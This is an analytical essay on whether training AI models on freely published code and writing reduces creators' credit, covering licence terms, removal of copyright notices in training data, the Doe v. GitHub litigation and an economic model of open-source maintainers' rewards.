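# Does training AI models on freely published work reduce the credit and recognition that creators receive, and does it matter?

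## What credit means for freely published work, and how AI models use that work

Freely published work is software, writing, images and other material that its makers let anyone read, copy and build on for free. Examples include open-source code, Wikipedia, question-and-answer forums and open-access papers. This work and the communities that maintain it form a knowledge commons. The makers often earn nothing directly from the people who use their work. Many of them do get credit: their name on the work, readers and users who know they made it, and any reputation or paid work that follows.

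Companies now train AI models on freely published work, and people ask the models for code and explanations that they used to look up on an author's page. The answers usually omit the author's name. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, argue that today's generative models would not exist without the commons, and that the people who provide it get too little attribution and recognition from the models. Others doubt that creators lose much, or anything, from this.

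### What an author gets back

A programmer might write a small library, a package of code that other programs can use, to read dates in untidy formats. She might put it on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse. A writer might post an article on how tide tables work and license it under Creative Commons BY (CC BY), which lets anyone republish or adapt it, even for profit, as long as they credit him.

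When a developer publishes a software library, her name appears in the licence file, and it stays with every project that copies the code and keeps that file. People who want to use the library read its documentation and learn there who made it. Some report bugs or ask questions in public, and some star the project on GitHub, a public mark of approval. An employer may look through the code before an interview. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) lists the returns that maintainers, who look after such projects, may get: reputation and career openings, consulting and support work that starts from the documentation or a public discussion, and sales of extras such as a hosted version. Much of this depends on users visiting the project themselves.

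Credit works more simply for the writer. A site that republishes his article prints his name and a link, some readers follow the link, and a few of them subscribe or commission something. *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a briefing from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences, treats attribution as a path from new work back to old that sometimes brings traffic and money. Attribution also shows respect and helps anyone who wants to check a claim.

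Most people who published their work freely received little recognition long before AI. Koren and colleagues report that only 10.32 million of the roughly 125 million repositories (project folders) on GitHub have ever received a star. The typical author of free code had little visibility to lose, so any loss falls mainly on the minority who had been noticed and on newcomers who hoped to join them.

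Credit covers three things. Attribution is naming the author or source of a work where someone uses it. Visibility is how many people come across the work and know whose it is, which shows up in visits, questions, stars and citations. Recognition is the esteem, reputation and career benefits that follow.

Attribution, visibility and recognition usually go together, but a creator can have one without the others. A phone app may include a developer's free date library and reproduce its licence notice on a screen that nobody opens, which gives her attribution but no visibility. Programmers may also paste her date function into their own code without the notice, so she loses attribution there even if the library's page draws as many visitors as before. Recognition can decline even when her name is on a popular project, because the project stops being good evidence of her skill if employers begin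 to suspect that a model wrote the code. Use is different from all three. Downloads of the library could double because software installs it automatically, in a year when fewer people than ever learn who wrote it.

### What the licences require

The legal duties cover only part of this. *The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, requires the copyright line and the permission notice to appear in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. It does not require anyone to name the programmer elsewhere, such as on a website, or to tell customers about her.

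Such licences are called "permissive". Copyleft licences add the condition that anyone who passes the software on, modified or not, must give recipients the same freedom to copy and change it, as the GNU Project explains in *What is Copyleft?*. A company that distributes a modified version must therefore offer that version on the same terms. The *GNU General Public License (GPL3)*, the GNU Project's own copyleft licence, also gives names some protection by requiring people who pass on exact copies of the source code to put a copyright notice conspicuously on each one. CC BY has stricter naming requirements than MIT. Anyone reusing the article must give appropriate credit, link to the licence and indicate any changes, though they may do so in any reasonable manner.

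All of these licences rest on copyright, which covers expression, meaning the particular code or wording, but not ideas, facts or methods. Someone who studies the date library, works out how it distinguishes 3 April from 4 March, and writes their own version does not have to include a notice. Under US law, an infringement claim requires copying of original elements of the work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. By convention, people often give credit even where copyright doesn't require it. Scholars, for example, cite the source of an idea although no licence compels them to.

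Even before generative AI arrived, programmers were unsure what code they could copy. In *Why Generative AI Guidance is Essential to Contributors of Open Source*, Shaposhnik, writing as head of legal affairs at the Apache Software Foundation, recalls developers wondering whether they could include a seemingly trivial line of code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

Developers copy works when they download and convert them, and again as training runs. The U.S. Copyright Office concludes that these steps fall under the owner's right of reproduction. Developers may not need permission, however, because copyright law has exceptions, such as fair use in the United States. Creative Commons advises AI developers that the terms of a CC licence do not apply where an exception does. Even where permission is necessary, the licence requires attribution only when someone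 publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, so copying the tide article onto a company's own machines would not trigger that requirement.

The law is unsettled on whether licence conditions apply to AI training. According to Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026), they do not apply in many cases but might in others. In its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (September 2026), the organisation keeps its advice to authors largely unchanged and concedes that licensing alone cannot address all of AI's effects on sharing.

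### What happens to a name in training

Suppose a company collects both works. Its engineers first clean the data. They remove menus and "read more" buttons from web text and in some instances, the U.S. Copyright Office notes, the name of the author or owner. They may also remove the notices from code, a practice that has already led to lawsuits. *OpenCoder* (2024), the report on an openly documented code model, states that more than 15 per cent of the code files carried a copyright notice at the top. The team removed these notices as repetitive, irrelevant to coding tasks and possibly bad for performance. It also removed duplicates, using star counts to help choose which of several identical files to keep. If a more popular project had copied a file, the copy could therefore be kept instead of the original. The code-processing pipeline in *Steel-LLM* (2025), which documents a Chinese-centred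 language model, removes copyright notices, email addresses and links.

Engineers can keep links to the original work when they build a training dataset. *Common Corpus* (2025), a large open dataset, includes a direct link to the original on GitHub for all its code. But these links do not carry over into the model because of how training works.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a document the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program compares this with the token that did come next. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the usual penalty is −log *p*: about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. The program then shifts the weights slightly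 in the direction that lowers the penalty. In the simplest version,

new weights = old weights − step size × average slope of the penalty over a batch of examples,

and the process repeats over an enormous number of batches.

Training loses track of authorship because it averages the effects of many documents. One batch may hold a piece of the date library alongside recipes and court rulings, and together they adjust the same weights. Ordinary training keeps no record of which document changed which weight, and the next batch changes those weights again. The library leaves only a slight change in how the model is likely to continue date-handling code, mixed in with the changes from everybody else's date-handling code.

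Leaving the notice in the file would not help much. The model would be trained to predict the programmer's name like any other text, which would make it slightly more likely to produce her name after the word "Copyright" at the top of a similar file, but this would not tie her name to an answer about dates.

Some creators' names survive training. A model can usually identify Dickens as the writer of *A Tale of Two Cities* because so many documents mention him and the book together. Few documents mention a small software library together with its author, so how well known creators are before training probably has a large effect on whether models name them afterwards. Models can also retain passages. The U.S. Copyright Office relies on the researchers A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who explain that the patterns in a model may be highly abstract, highly specific or anywhere in between.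 At the most specific, the pattern is the training text itself, which is called memorisation. Researchers disagree about how much memorisation matters, but a duty to keep the notice applies most clearly to a long memorised passage.

### How retrieval differs

Many AI systems now also look things up while answering. When a user asks about tides, for example, the system sends a query to a search engine and adds the text of the top results to the model's input, and the model uses that text to write an answer. Because the system has each result's text and address when it answers, it can link to the source.

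Creative Commons gives different advice on training and retrieval to developers who want to follow its licences whether or not the law obliges them to. For training, attribution could be a simple link to the source of the dataset, while for retrieval the ideal is a link to the particular work behind each answer. A link to a dataset of millions of documents does very little for the person who wrote one of them.

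A system may have a source's address and still not show it. Creative Commons' July 2026 article *Attribution in the Age of AI* cites a study led by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30 per cent of responses from leading search-enabled models gave no attribution. When a link does appear, it shows that some page supports the claim, but other sources may have shaped the answer without being listed. Readers may also not click the link, since they already have what they came for. According to the article, an author can receive attribution and still lose the traffic that funded the work.

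### Three causes of lost credit

If the programmer finds that fewer people know her name, AI could be responsible in at least three ways, and testing each one requires different evidence.

One is the training itself. A model can write date-handling code on request, so the user doesn't need a library and never learns who wrote it. Training made this possible, and the library author's code was in the training data, but its contribution may be tiny. If the company had left out her library and kept everyone else's, the model might well write much the same function. Training on freely published work as a whole can therefore displace authors even if including any one of them made almost no difference, so it is hard to say what a given author has lost by being in the data.

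Another is people asking a model instead of visiting the source. The writer loses a reader whenever someone gets the tide explanation from a chatbot and stops there, whether the answer came from his article in the training data, from a copy the system just fetched, or from other people's pages on the same subject.

The last is unseen installation by coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write and run code with little human direction. An agent can pick a package, install it and connect it to the rest of a program. Koren and colleagues point out that the person in charge may not know which components went in, so a package can gain a user who has never heard of its author. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a study plan with no results yet, notes that agents introduce outside packages without explicit instruction and proposes to measure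 how completely they disclose them.

How common this is remains uncertain. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, describe agents as increasingly adding, removing and updating packages in real projects. But Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by agents and found that 29.5 per cent imported a library, while only 1.3 per cent added a new dependency, meaning an outside package the project had not used before. This figure may understate how often agents choose packages for people with no programming background, because pull requests usually go to existing projects, whereas an agent building an application from scratch has to choose all of its packages.

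A model could divert visitors or install packages unseen with little or no training on the work itself. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tested models on less common libraries and found that supplying the relevant documentation with the request improved the models' correct use of those libraries by 83 to 220 per cent. Training on a library still helps. *To See is Not to Master* (2026), which studied private libraries, found that models given the specifications and source code of exactly the functions they needed still did worse than with a method that trains them to use the library. But an agent can install the date library unnoticed even if it doesn't use it as well as possible.

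So the programmer could keep her code out of every training set and still continue to lose visitors, as long as her documentation is public and capable general models exist. Those models do need to be trained on a great deal of people's work, so training is still an indirect cause. Her visitor numbers might also have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a better rival library or a change in how a search engine ranks pages.

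### Where people part ways

Some of the disagreement is about what authors are owed. One person may think the programmer's name should be on what a model makes from her code, whether or not leaving it off harms her. Another may value credit only for the benefits it brings, and would worry only if authors stopped publishing because they weren't getting it. A third may think she gave the library away to help people read dates correctly, and that more people now do.

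The remaining questions are factual. Can anyone trace a model's output to the work it depends on, well enough to name the people who made it? Do people visit freely published work, cite it and question its authors less than they used to, and how much of any decline is due to AI? How much money or how many readers would authors give up to keep their names attached to their work? Do they publish less when they expect a model to be trained on what they write?

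## The view that credit is owed and that training removes it

Some programmers believe that AI companies owe attribution to the people whose code they train on, whether or not those people lose anything by going unnamed. They developed this argument in response to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, released Copilot in June 2022. OpenAI had trained the model behind it on public code, including code on GitHub.

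### Butterick's case against Copilot

Matthew Butterick, in *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, an essay from that month, treats a licence as part of the gift. He is a lawyer who has also taken part in open source for more than 20 years. He usually releases his software under the MIT licence and expects users to follow its terms, as he follows the terms of the code he builds on. For example, he can't put GPL code into an MIT project, because he would be granting permissions that nobody gave him.

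Butterick writes that Copilot "completely severs the connection between its inputs" and its outputs. A programmer who accepts a suggestion receives code with no author or licence attached. Microsoft told users to check the code for intellectual-property problems themselves, but Butterick thought this was impossible because users had no way to learn where any of it came from.

At that point he wasn't worried about open source itself, because he assumed that careful companies would ban such tools to keep their own code clean. They didn't, as he acknowledged in an update in early 2026. But he had changed his mind about the danger by October 2022, when he put up a second page asking programmers to help him investigate a possible lawsuit. With Copilot, Butterick wrote there, "open-source users never have to know who made their software." They would get what they wanted inside Microsoft's product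 and stop visiting the repositories, mailing lists and discussion boards where projects find testers and contributors. "Over time, this process will starve these communities," he predicted. He wrote that open-source authors don't work for money but do get something in return, and that a large part of it is the people who gather around a project.

Butterick makes two separate claims. His prediction about starved communities can be tested against visitor numbers and contribution records. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, mocked it as a fear of scarcity where nothing is scarce. Butterick's claim about the debt doesn't depend on the prediction, because if Copilot's users owe an author a notice, they owe it however busy her project is.

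He does not object to training as such. He can imagine a friendlier Copilot that programmers join voluntarily or get paid to improve. He also opposes new licences that forbid AI training, because restrictions on use have never been part of open source. He thinks AI systems should meet the same standard as human users.

### Laundering and reciprocity

Drew DeVault (2022) makes the harshest version of this accusation in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*. He discloses that he founded a company that competes with GitHub. "Free software is not an unqualified gift," he writes. Even the most permissive licences require a copyright notice.

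Suppose a company wants to use a GPL-licensed function but doesn't want to release its own program under the GPL. It asks a model for the function instead of copying it. If the output carries no obligations, the company can use the code without following the GPL's terms, and it can plausibly say it never knew about them. DeVault argues that if Microsoft is right about the law, anyone can get around a free-software licence by training a model to repeat the code they want.

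DeVault's example comes from the programmer Armin Ronacher, who got Copilot to reproduce a famous GPL function, the "fast inverse square root", word for word. Copilot added a licence notice, but it was for the wrong licence and named someone who hadn't written the code. DeVault concedes that the prompt was chosen to provoke this. Sean O'Brien, the founder of Yale Privacy Lab, calls the problem "license amnesia", a gentler name that doesn't imply anyone meant to lose the terms.

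Authors who choose copyleft have a further complaint. Some of them describe it as a covenant of reciprocity, under which others may build on their code if they share what they build. If a company gets the date library's code out of a model and sells a closed product based on it, the library's author loses her notice. She and everyone else also lose the improvements that the GPL would have obliged the company to share, which printing her name next to the output wouldn't restore.

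This second loss is the main concern of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends copyleft. *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* (2022), by its policy fellow Bradley Kühn, starts from the principle that software freedom is the goal and copyleft only a strategy. In June 2021, Kühn had asked GitHub and Microsoft for legal authority to support their view that training is fair use. They gave him none, according to a passage that Butterick quotes. The Conservancy left GitHub in the summer of 2022, as The Next Web reported in *GitHub Copilot works so well because it steals open-source code* (2022), and in 2026 was still urging others to leave.

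The Software Freedom Conservancy's work on the tools themselves has become more practical. In October 2024 it published a joint statement on machine-assisted programming, which *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) described as aspirational. In June 2026 it published *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, for people who already use AI when they contribute to free software. The Conservancy admits in the preamble that one statement or a few blog posts can't deal with the problem.

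### The argument, premise by premise

Without the polemic, the argument runs as follows:

1. The author gave her work away on condition that copies carry her notice.
2. The model's output depends on her work.
3. The output does not carry the notice.
4. So someone has broken the condition.

The first premise is true of most open-source code, but anyone who uploads code to GitHub also accepts the site's terms of service. Michael Weinberg, a lawyer who works with open source, wrote a sympathetic but divided response to Butterick in October 2022. In it, he passes on Franklin Graves's suggestion that those terms may already allow GitHub to build Copilot from the uploads. If so, GitHub never needed the open-source licence. Companies without such an agreement with the author would still need the licence or a legal exception.

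The second premise is the main problem. The MIT condition applies to copies and substantial portions, and an output can depend on a work without containing any of it. DeVault argues that the model itself is a derivative work, since it results from applying an algorithm to the code, and that its obligations extend to whatever it writes. By that reasoning, a table of how often each letter occurs in a novel would also be a derivative work, and nobody thinks it is. Whether the MIT condition applies depends on how much of the author's own expression survives in the model and reappears in its output, which varies a great deal from one passage to the next.

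The premise is solid when a model reproduces a long passage. Butterick cites Tim Davis, a professor at Texas A&M University, who showed Copilot reproducing large chunks of his code. One of Davis's prompts asked for a sparse matrix transpose "in the style of Tim Davis". If the name helped to produce the code, the model had kept some link between Davis and his work, but that link could help only users who already knew to ask for him. Someone who got the same code from a prompt that didn't name Davis would not have learned that he wrote it.

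How often models repeat their training data is an empirical question. Weinberg's impression was that most of Copilot's answers combined code from many repositories, which made it more like a faster way to find an answer on Stack Overflow than an index of open-source code. When an answer combines many sources, no single author can say that the model copied her, even though the authors together supplied nearly everything in it.

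The third premise is usually true, and it can become true in two ways. Engineers may delete the notices from files before training, as the OpenCoder team did, or the notices may stay in the data and the model may write code without one. The author goes unnamed either way and may not care which happened. The difference matters in American courts, because a law against removing names applies only if somebody removed one.

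Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion may not follow. Weinberg explains that if the copying is fair use, the copier can ignore the licence's obligations. Butterick had accepted this in June 2022, but added that fair use in training would not settle the status of the output, which seems right. A user who publishes a page of somebody's GPL code from a model's output has still published that code, regardless of whether the training was legal. The user is in an awkward position, because nothing told them that the code had an author.

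### The comparison with human learners

Programmers often learn from each other's code without crediting anyone, and DeVault agrees that someone who studies free software and applies its lessons to an original project owes no notice. He denies that a model does anything similar, calling machine learning "a glorified pattern recognition and reproduction engine" with perhaps a little originality. That description was defensible in 2022, but it is hard to maintain now that models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

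The comparison can be kept without his description of the technology. A person who learns from the date library has usually visited it. She knows whose work it is and may report a bug, recommend the library to a colleague or remember the author's name when her company is hiring. The law requires none of this, but authors get it from human learners anyway. When a model learns from the library and then answers a thousand people, those people get the lesson without coming across the author. So the comparison shows that learning need not break a licence, but not that authors benefit equally from both kinds of learner.

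Weinberg answers this too, arguing that most users never engaged with the author in the first place. He describes himself as a very bad coder who gratefully imports other people's libraries and contributes nothing to them, so Copilot would change his direct involvement with open source "from zero to zero". He quotes Nadia Asparouhova, who writes in *Working in Public* that a few developers do most of the work on a typical project while many more people use it passively, and that some maintainers have more casual interactions than they can manage.

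That is a good reason to doubt that Copilot did much harm in 2022, when Butterick compared its code to the work of a talented 12-year-old. But Weinberg limited his conclusion to Copilot as it was then. Asked whether a much better tool would have the effects Butterick feared, his answer was "Maybe?". The tools are now much better, and agents can choose and install packages on their own, so his argument is less reassuring now.

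He also doubted that copyright was the right instrument, since stretching it to solve this problem could have side effects. A critic at boxofcables.dev went further in *The GitHub Copilot Lawsuit Threatens Open Source and Human Progress*, arguing that a victory for Butterick's side would damage free software more than anything it complained of. The worry is reasonable because programmers who write free software constantly reuse and imitate existing code, and a broader right to sue over resemblance could be used against them too.

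### *Doe v. GitHub*

On 3 November 2022 Butterick and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm filed a class action in San Francisco on behalf of anonymous programmers against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. Butterick (2022) said that day that the case covered 11 popular licences that all require the author's name and copyright notice, including MIT, the GPL and Apache.

The claim that went furthest relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law. The section prohibits intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a copyright notice. It also prohibits distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed this information. Both prohibitions apply only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that the act will help or conceal an infringement.

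Judge Jon Tigar dismissed several other claims, including fraud, in May 2023 (Knowing Machines, *Doe 1 v. GitHub*). He dismissed the DMCA claim in 2024 because it did not meet the identicality requirement, which says that the work missing its notice must be identical to the original (Maria Sinatra, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, 2024). The programmers had examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" versions of their code, but Tigar held that this was not enough because they had not found a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work" (Law360, *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*). He let the breach of contract claims continue (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024).

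If only identical copies count, the law doesn't cover a model's output that differs from the original by one renamed variable. But counting near-copies might expose people to claims over routine code that many programmers write in almost the same way. In September 2024 Tigar allowed the programmers to take the question to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit before he dealt with the rest of the case.

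The Ninth Circuit ruled against the programmers on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), Judge Eric Miller accepted that they faced a substantial risk of injury, which gave them the right to sue, but rejected their claim about Copilot's output. He wrote that, by the programmers' own account, Copilot creates "new works that never contained that information" rather than taking a notice off an existing copy. Because he based this on the meaning of "remove or alter" and not on how closely the output resembles the original, even a word-for-word reproduction would seem to fall outside the law if the model generated it afresh.

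The programmers also had a theory that the companies removed the notices from the input, at the training stage. The court declined to consider it because the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it, as Law360 reports in *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. So the Ninth Circuit has not ruled on the situation that looks most like ordinary removal, in which an engineer's script deletes the author's name from the top of a file.

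Joe Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had argued in the case that Congress never created a new right of attribution. The programmers had denied wanting one in the *Appellants' Reply Brief* by Saveri, Young and Butterick (2025). Larissa Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, written before the ruling, reads section 1202 more generously, as a requirement that the information be copied whenever the work is. Under that reading, leaving the notice out would be enough for a claim, without proof that it had been there to remove.

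The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in nine western states, but courts elsewhere may disagree. In December 2025 a New York judge allowed claims to go forward that OpenAI had intentionally removed copyright information, according to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). In California, Anthropic cited Miller's opinion against a similar claim by music publishers the day after it was issued, according to PayAuthors (2026), a site that tracks these lawsuits.

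The only claims left in *Doe v. GitHub* are two for breach of contract, which were outside the appeal. A contract claim is closer to the four-step argument than the DMCA claim was, because it depends on whether someone accepted terms and failed to keep them, not on whether anyone removed anything.

### What other courts have decided about training

Courts have mostly decided cases about training on the basis of copying and harm to the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's training on books was fair use. Judge William Alsup reached a similar result for Anthropic the same week, though not for the pirated books it had kept. A year later the writers who had sued Meta asked for permission to appeal, pointing out that judges had already disagreed on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

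In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court specified that this was not a generative AI case. In November ROSS asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

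European courts have concentrated on whether a model contains copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that this counted as reproduction. The Munich case also included a complaint that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters, but the court rejected it.

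Naming the author would have changed little in most of these cases, because attribution isn't one of the four factors that American courts must weigh in deciding fair use. A company could lose despite printing the right name beside every answer, because its product replaces the original, or win without naming anyone. In a separate order on the authors' claim that Meta removed copyright notices, Chhabria (2025) reasons that a company can't intend to assist an infringement if the use is fair and the company believes that it is. In his court, then, a company that wins on copying also defeats the claim about the missing name.

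### Duties that no licence creates

Plagiarism and copyright infringement are different wrongs. Someone who publishes a chapter of Darwin under her own name commits plagiarism but not infringement, because the copyright has expired. Uploading a new textbook without permission infringes copyright, but it isn't plagiarism if the author's name stays on it. Scholars also have a duty to credit the sources of ideas and methods, which copyright does not protect. An AI company could therefore win all of these lawsuits and still owe people credit.

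In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues report the view of a committee of five outside experts that the earlier human work on which a recent AI proof rests had not received proper credit. OpenAI released the computer-checked proof on 26 October 2026, and the committee accepted it in November. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, as Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*; the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

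This complaint makes sense even if nobody shows that the model copied a sentence. A proof can be new and correct and still owe a great deal to other people, so "learning is not copying" can be a complete answer to a licence claim without answering a claim about credit. Mathematicians expect whoever publishes a result to say what it builds on, so that readers can find the ideas and the people who had them can get recognition.

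The proof is weaker evidence about training. A mathematician who built on the same earlier work could also have failed to credit it properly, and a company can add credits to a proof before releasing it, however it trained the model. A proof also has a publisher and a small group of readers who know the literature well enough to notice an omission. When a chatbot explains how to read an untidily formatted date, nobody is in a position to add the missing credit or notice that it is missing.

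Scholars don't credit everything they use. They use calculus without citing Newton, and programmers write loops without naming who invented them. The duty to give credit covers contributions that are specific, not yet common knowledge, and traceable to someone. If the date library has an ingenious way to tell 3 April from 4 March, a person who knowingly borrows it ought to say so. But much of the library is probably ordinary code that thousands of others have also written, and it is hard to see what a model's users would owe the library's author for that.

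The Next Web makes the moral case by analogy, arguing that a photographer who charges nothing for a picture is still entitled to credit, ethically as well as legally. This is persuasive for a whole picture, or for a function that a model repeats line by line. It is less persuasive for what a model learns from many works, since no one expects a photographer to list every picture she has learned from.

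An AI company may reply that it can't name its sources because training keeps no record of them, and that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In 2022 Butterick predicted that companies would defend themselves with "we don't really know how it works either". His criticism has some force, because the companies chose the design, and failing to keep a record of whom they owe credit doesn't remove the obligation. For most answers, though, there may never have been a usable record, because each author's share was too small to single out. The most a company could do in those cases is say what it trained on. It has much less of an excuse when the output is a long passage that it could have checked against its training data, or a research result that its staff had time to read before publishing it.

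## The view that credit pays for free work, with a model of open source

Someone who rejects every claim in *Doe v. GitHub* may still worry about lost credit. Even if nobody owes the date library's author a notice, recognition may be her reason for maintaining the library. If she loses it, she may stop, and everyone who relies on the library will be worse off. On this view, credit matters only for its effects, as an incentive to do unpaid work. The view fails if authors would publish just as much, and work of the same quality, without credit.

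### Signalling and careers

Open source interested economists because it looked irrational to them. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) asked why thousands of first-rate programmers would work for free on software that Fortune 500 companies then used. They found altruism an unsatisfying answer because it left unexplained why programmers would be more altruistic than people in other industries.

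Lerner and Tirole start their own answer with what a programmer gives up and what she gains. She mainly gives up time that she could have spent on her job or her degree. She may benefit at once, by fixing a bug that was holding up her own work or by having more fun than she does at the office. Other benefits come later, such as job offers, access to investors and the admiration of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole separate the hope of jobs and money from the wish for admiration, but they call both the signalling incentive, because in either case she gains by showing people what she can do.

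According to the theory they draw on, this incentive is stronger when the people who matter can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result reveals a lot about talent. Open source work is easy to see and reveals a lot about talent. Outsiders can't read the source code of most commercial products, but anyone can open the date library, see which parts its author wrote, and judge how hard the problem was and how cleverly she solved it. She also had no boss whose advice might explain the result.

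All this requires her name to stay on the work. Lerner and Tirole call giving credit to authors "essential" to the open source movement, and they quote the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote that secretly removing someone's name from a project is "one of the ultimate crimes" in that culture. The Apache web server project listed every contributor on its website, even people who had only pointed out a problem. Companies such as IBM hired many of its programmers, and the founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had all shown their talent in open source before they raised money.

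These stories are about people who succeeded, though, and Lerner and Tirole offered them as a preliminary exploration based on four projects. They also cite data on nearly 13,000 contributors, more than three-quarters of whom had contributed only once. One small patch is unlikely to have made many careers.

Programmers also had reasons other than credit to contribute. In three of the four projects, the founders had started from a technical problem in their own jobs, and many of Apache's newer contributors worked on it because their employers had assigned them to it. These programmers would fix a bug even if nobody learned who had fixed it. So the theory implies that without credit people would do less of the work they do to be noticed, but not that all free work would end.

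On this view, some lost visitors may not matter, because a signal works only if it reaches the right peers, employers and investors. If the people who now ask a chatbot to handle dates were never going to hire anyone, losing them doesn't harm the career of the library's author.

### A model in which visitors are the wage

Koren and colleagues built a mathematical model around this kind of wage in January 2026. The dollar amounts in the example below are invented, but the proportions come from their formulas and preferred values.

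Suppose 1,000 people each need one package. A developer pays $100 to build a program without knowing how good it will turn out to be. Most programs are mediocre and a few are excellent: the chance that quality exceeds *x* is *x* to the power −γ, with γ = 3. Once she has seen the result, she decides whether to share it. Sharing costs another $1,000, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep. It also brings her a reward for every user, say $100 in reputation, job prospects and consulting work. She shares the program if

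reward per user × number of users ≥ cost of sharing.

Better packages attract more users, and any package attracts fewer when it has more or better rivals. Developers keep joining until the expected gain from building a package no longer exceeds the $100 cost.

The 1,000 users bring in $100,000 in total. The worst package that anyone shares just earns back its $1,000, and the average one earns twice that. (The ratio is γ/(γ − σ), where σ = 1.5 measures how readily users swap one package for another.) So $100,000 ÷ $2,000 = 50 packages are shared. If building gets cheaper, more people try and competition gets tougher, but 50 packages are still shared because the cost of building isn't part of this calculation.

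Koren and colleagues then add AI agents to the model. After choosing a package, each user can work with it directly or through an agent, and a share *v* choose the agent. They assume that users who choose the agent bring the maintainer nothing, since these users never read the documentation or learn who wrote the package. The average reward per user therefore falls to (1 − *v*) of its old level. If *v* is 0.7, it falls from $100 to $30, and the total reward falls to $30,000. Sharing costs the same as before, so the average shared package still has to earn $2,000, and the total is enough for only 15 packages. The number of packages falls by 70 per cent because the total reward falls by that much.

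AI also has benefits in the model. Being able to use a package through an AI agent makes every package more useful, by a factor of (1 − *v*) to the power −1/θ, where θ = 3 measures how readily people switch between direct and AI-mediated use. When *v* is 0.7, the factor is 1.49. Developers benefit too, because they build new programs partly out of existing ones. Existing software has a weight of β = 1/3 in production, so the cost of building falls by about 12 per cent at first.

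The table shows the model's equilibrium outcomes. In the middle column, only developers use AI and everyone else still visits projects directly. Koren and colleagues regard this case as the short run.

| | Before AI | Only developers use AI | 70% of use goes through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per user | $100 | $100 | $30 |
| Packages shared | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Developers who build something | 500 | 581 | 129 |
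| Cost of building | $100 | $86 | $116 |
| Average quality (before AI = 100) | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| Value to users (before AI = 100) | 100 | 105 | 64 |

In the long run, entry (the number of developers who build something) falls by about 74 per cent, average quality by 5 per cent and value to users by 36 per cent. If only developers use AI, entry rises by 16 per cent. These figures use η = 1 − β/γ = 8/9. In the last column, entry is 0.3 raised to the power 1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/η = 1.125, and the exponents for quality and user value are 1/24 and 0.375. In the middle column, the exponent for entry is −1/8.

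Users lose because they have so few packages to choose from, even though each one has become 50 per cent more useful. The shortage also leaves developers with building costs 16 per cent higher than before AI, since the agent's help doesn't make up for the missing packages they would have built on.

Average quality barely changes because developers who stay out decide before they know how good their programs would have been. In the model, the number of excellent packages therefore falls at nearly the same rate as the number of mediocre ones. (According to the paper's introduction, the quality threshold for sharing rises, but under the paper's own formulas it falls by 5 per cent, the same as average quality.)

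A surviving package of a given quality ends up with three to four times as many users as before AI, because most of its rivals have gone. Only 30 per cent of those users engage with it directly, but its total reward is still about 8 per cent higher than before. So in the long run the model has far fewer recognised authors, and each of them gets about as much recognition as before.

This roughly fits what Koren told The Register, a technology news site, as PC Gamer quoted in *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper*. Koren expected high-quality projects to survive, promising new ones to struggle to get started, and maintainers of marginal ones to become discouraged. But the model compares only the beginning and the end. In the years between, established maintainers could lose most of their visitors long before their rivals give up.

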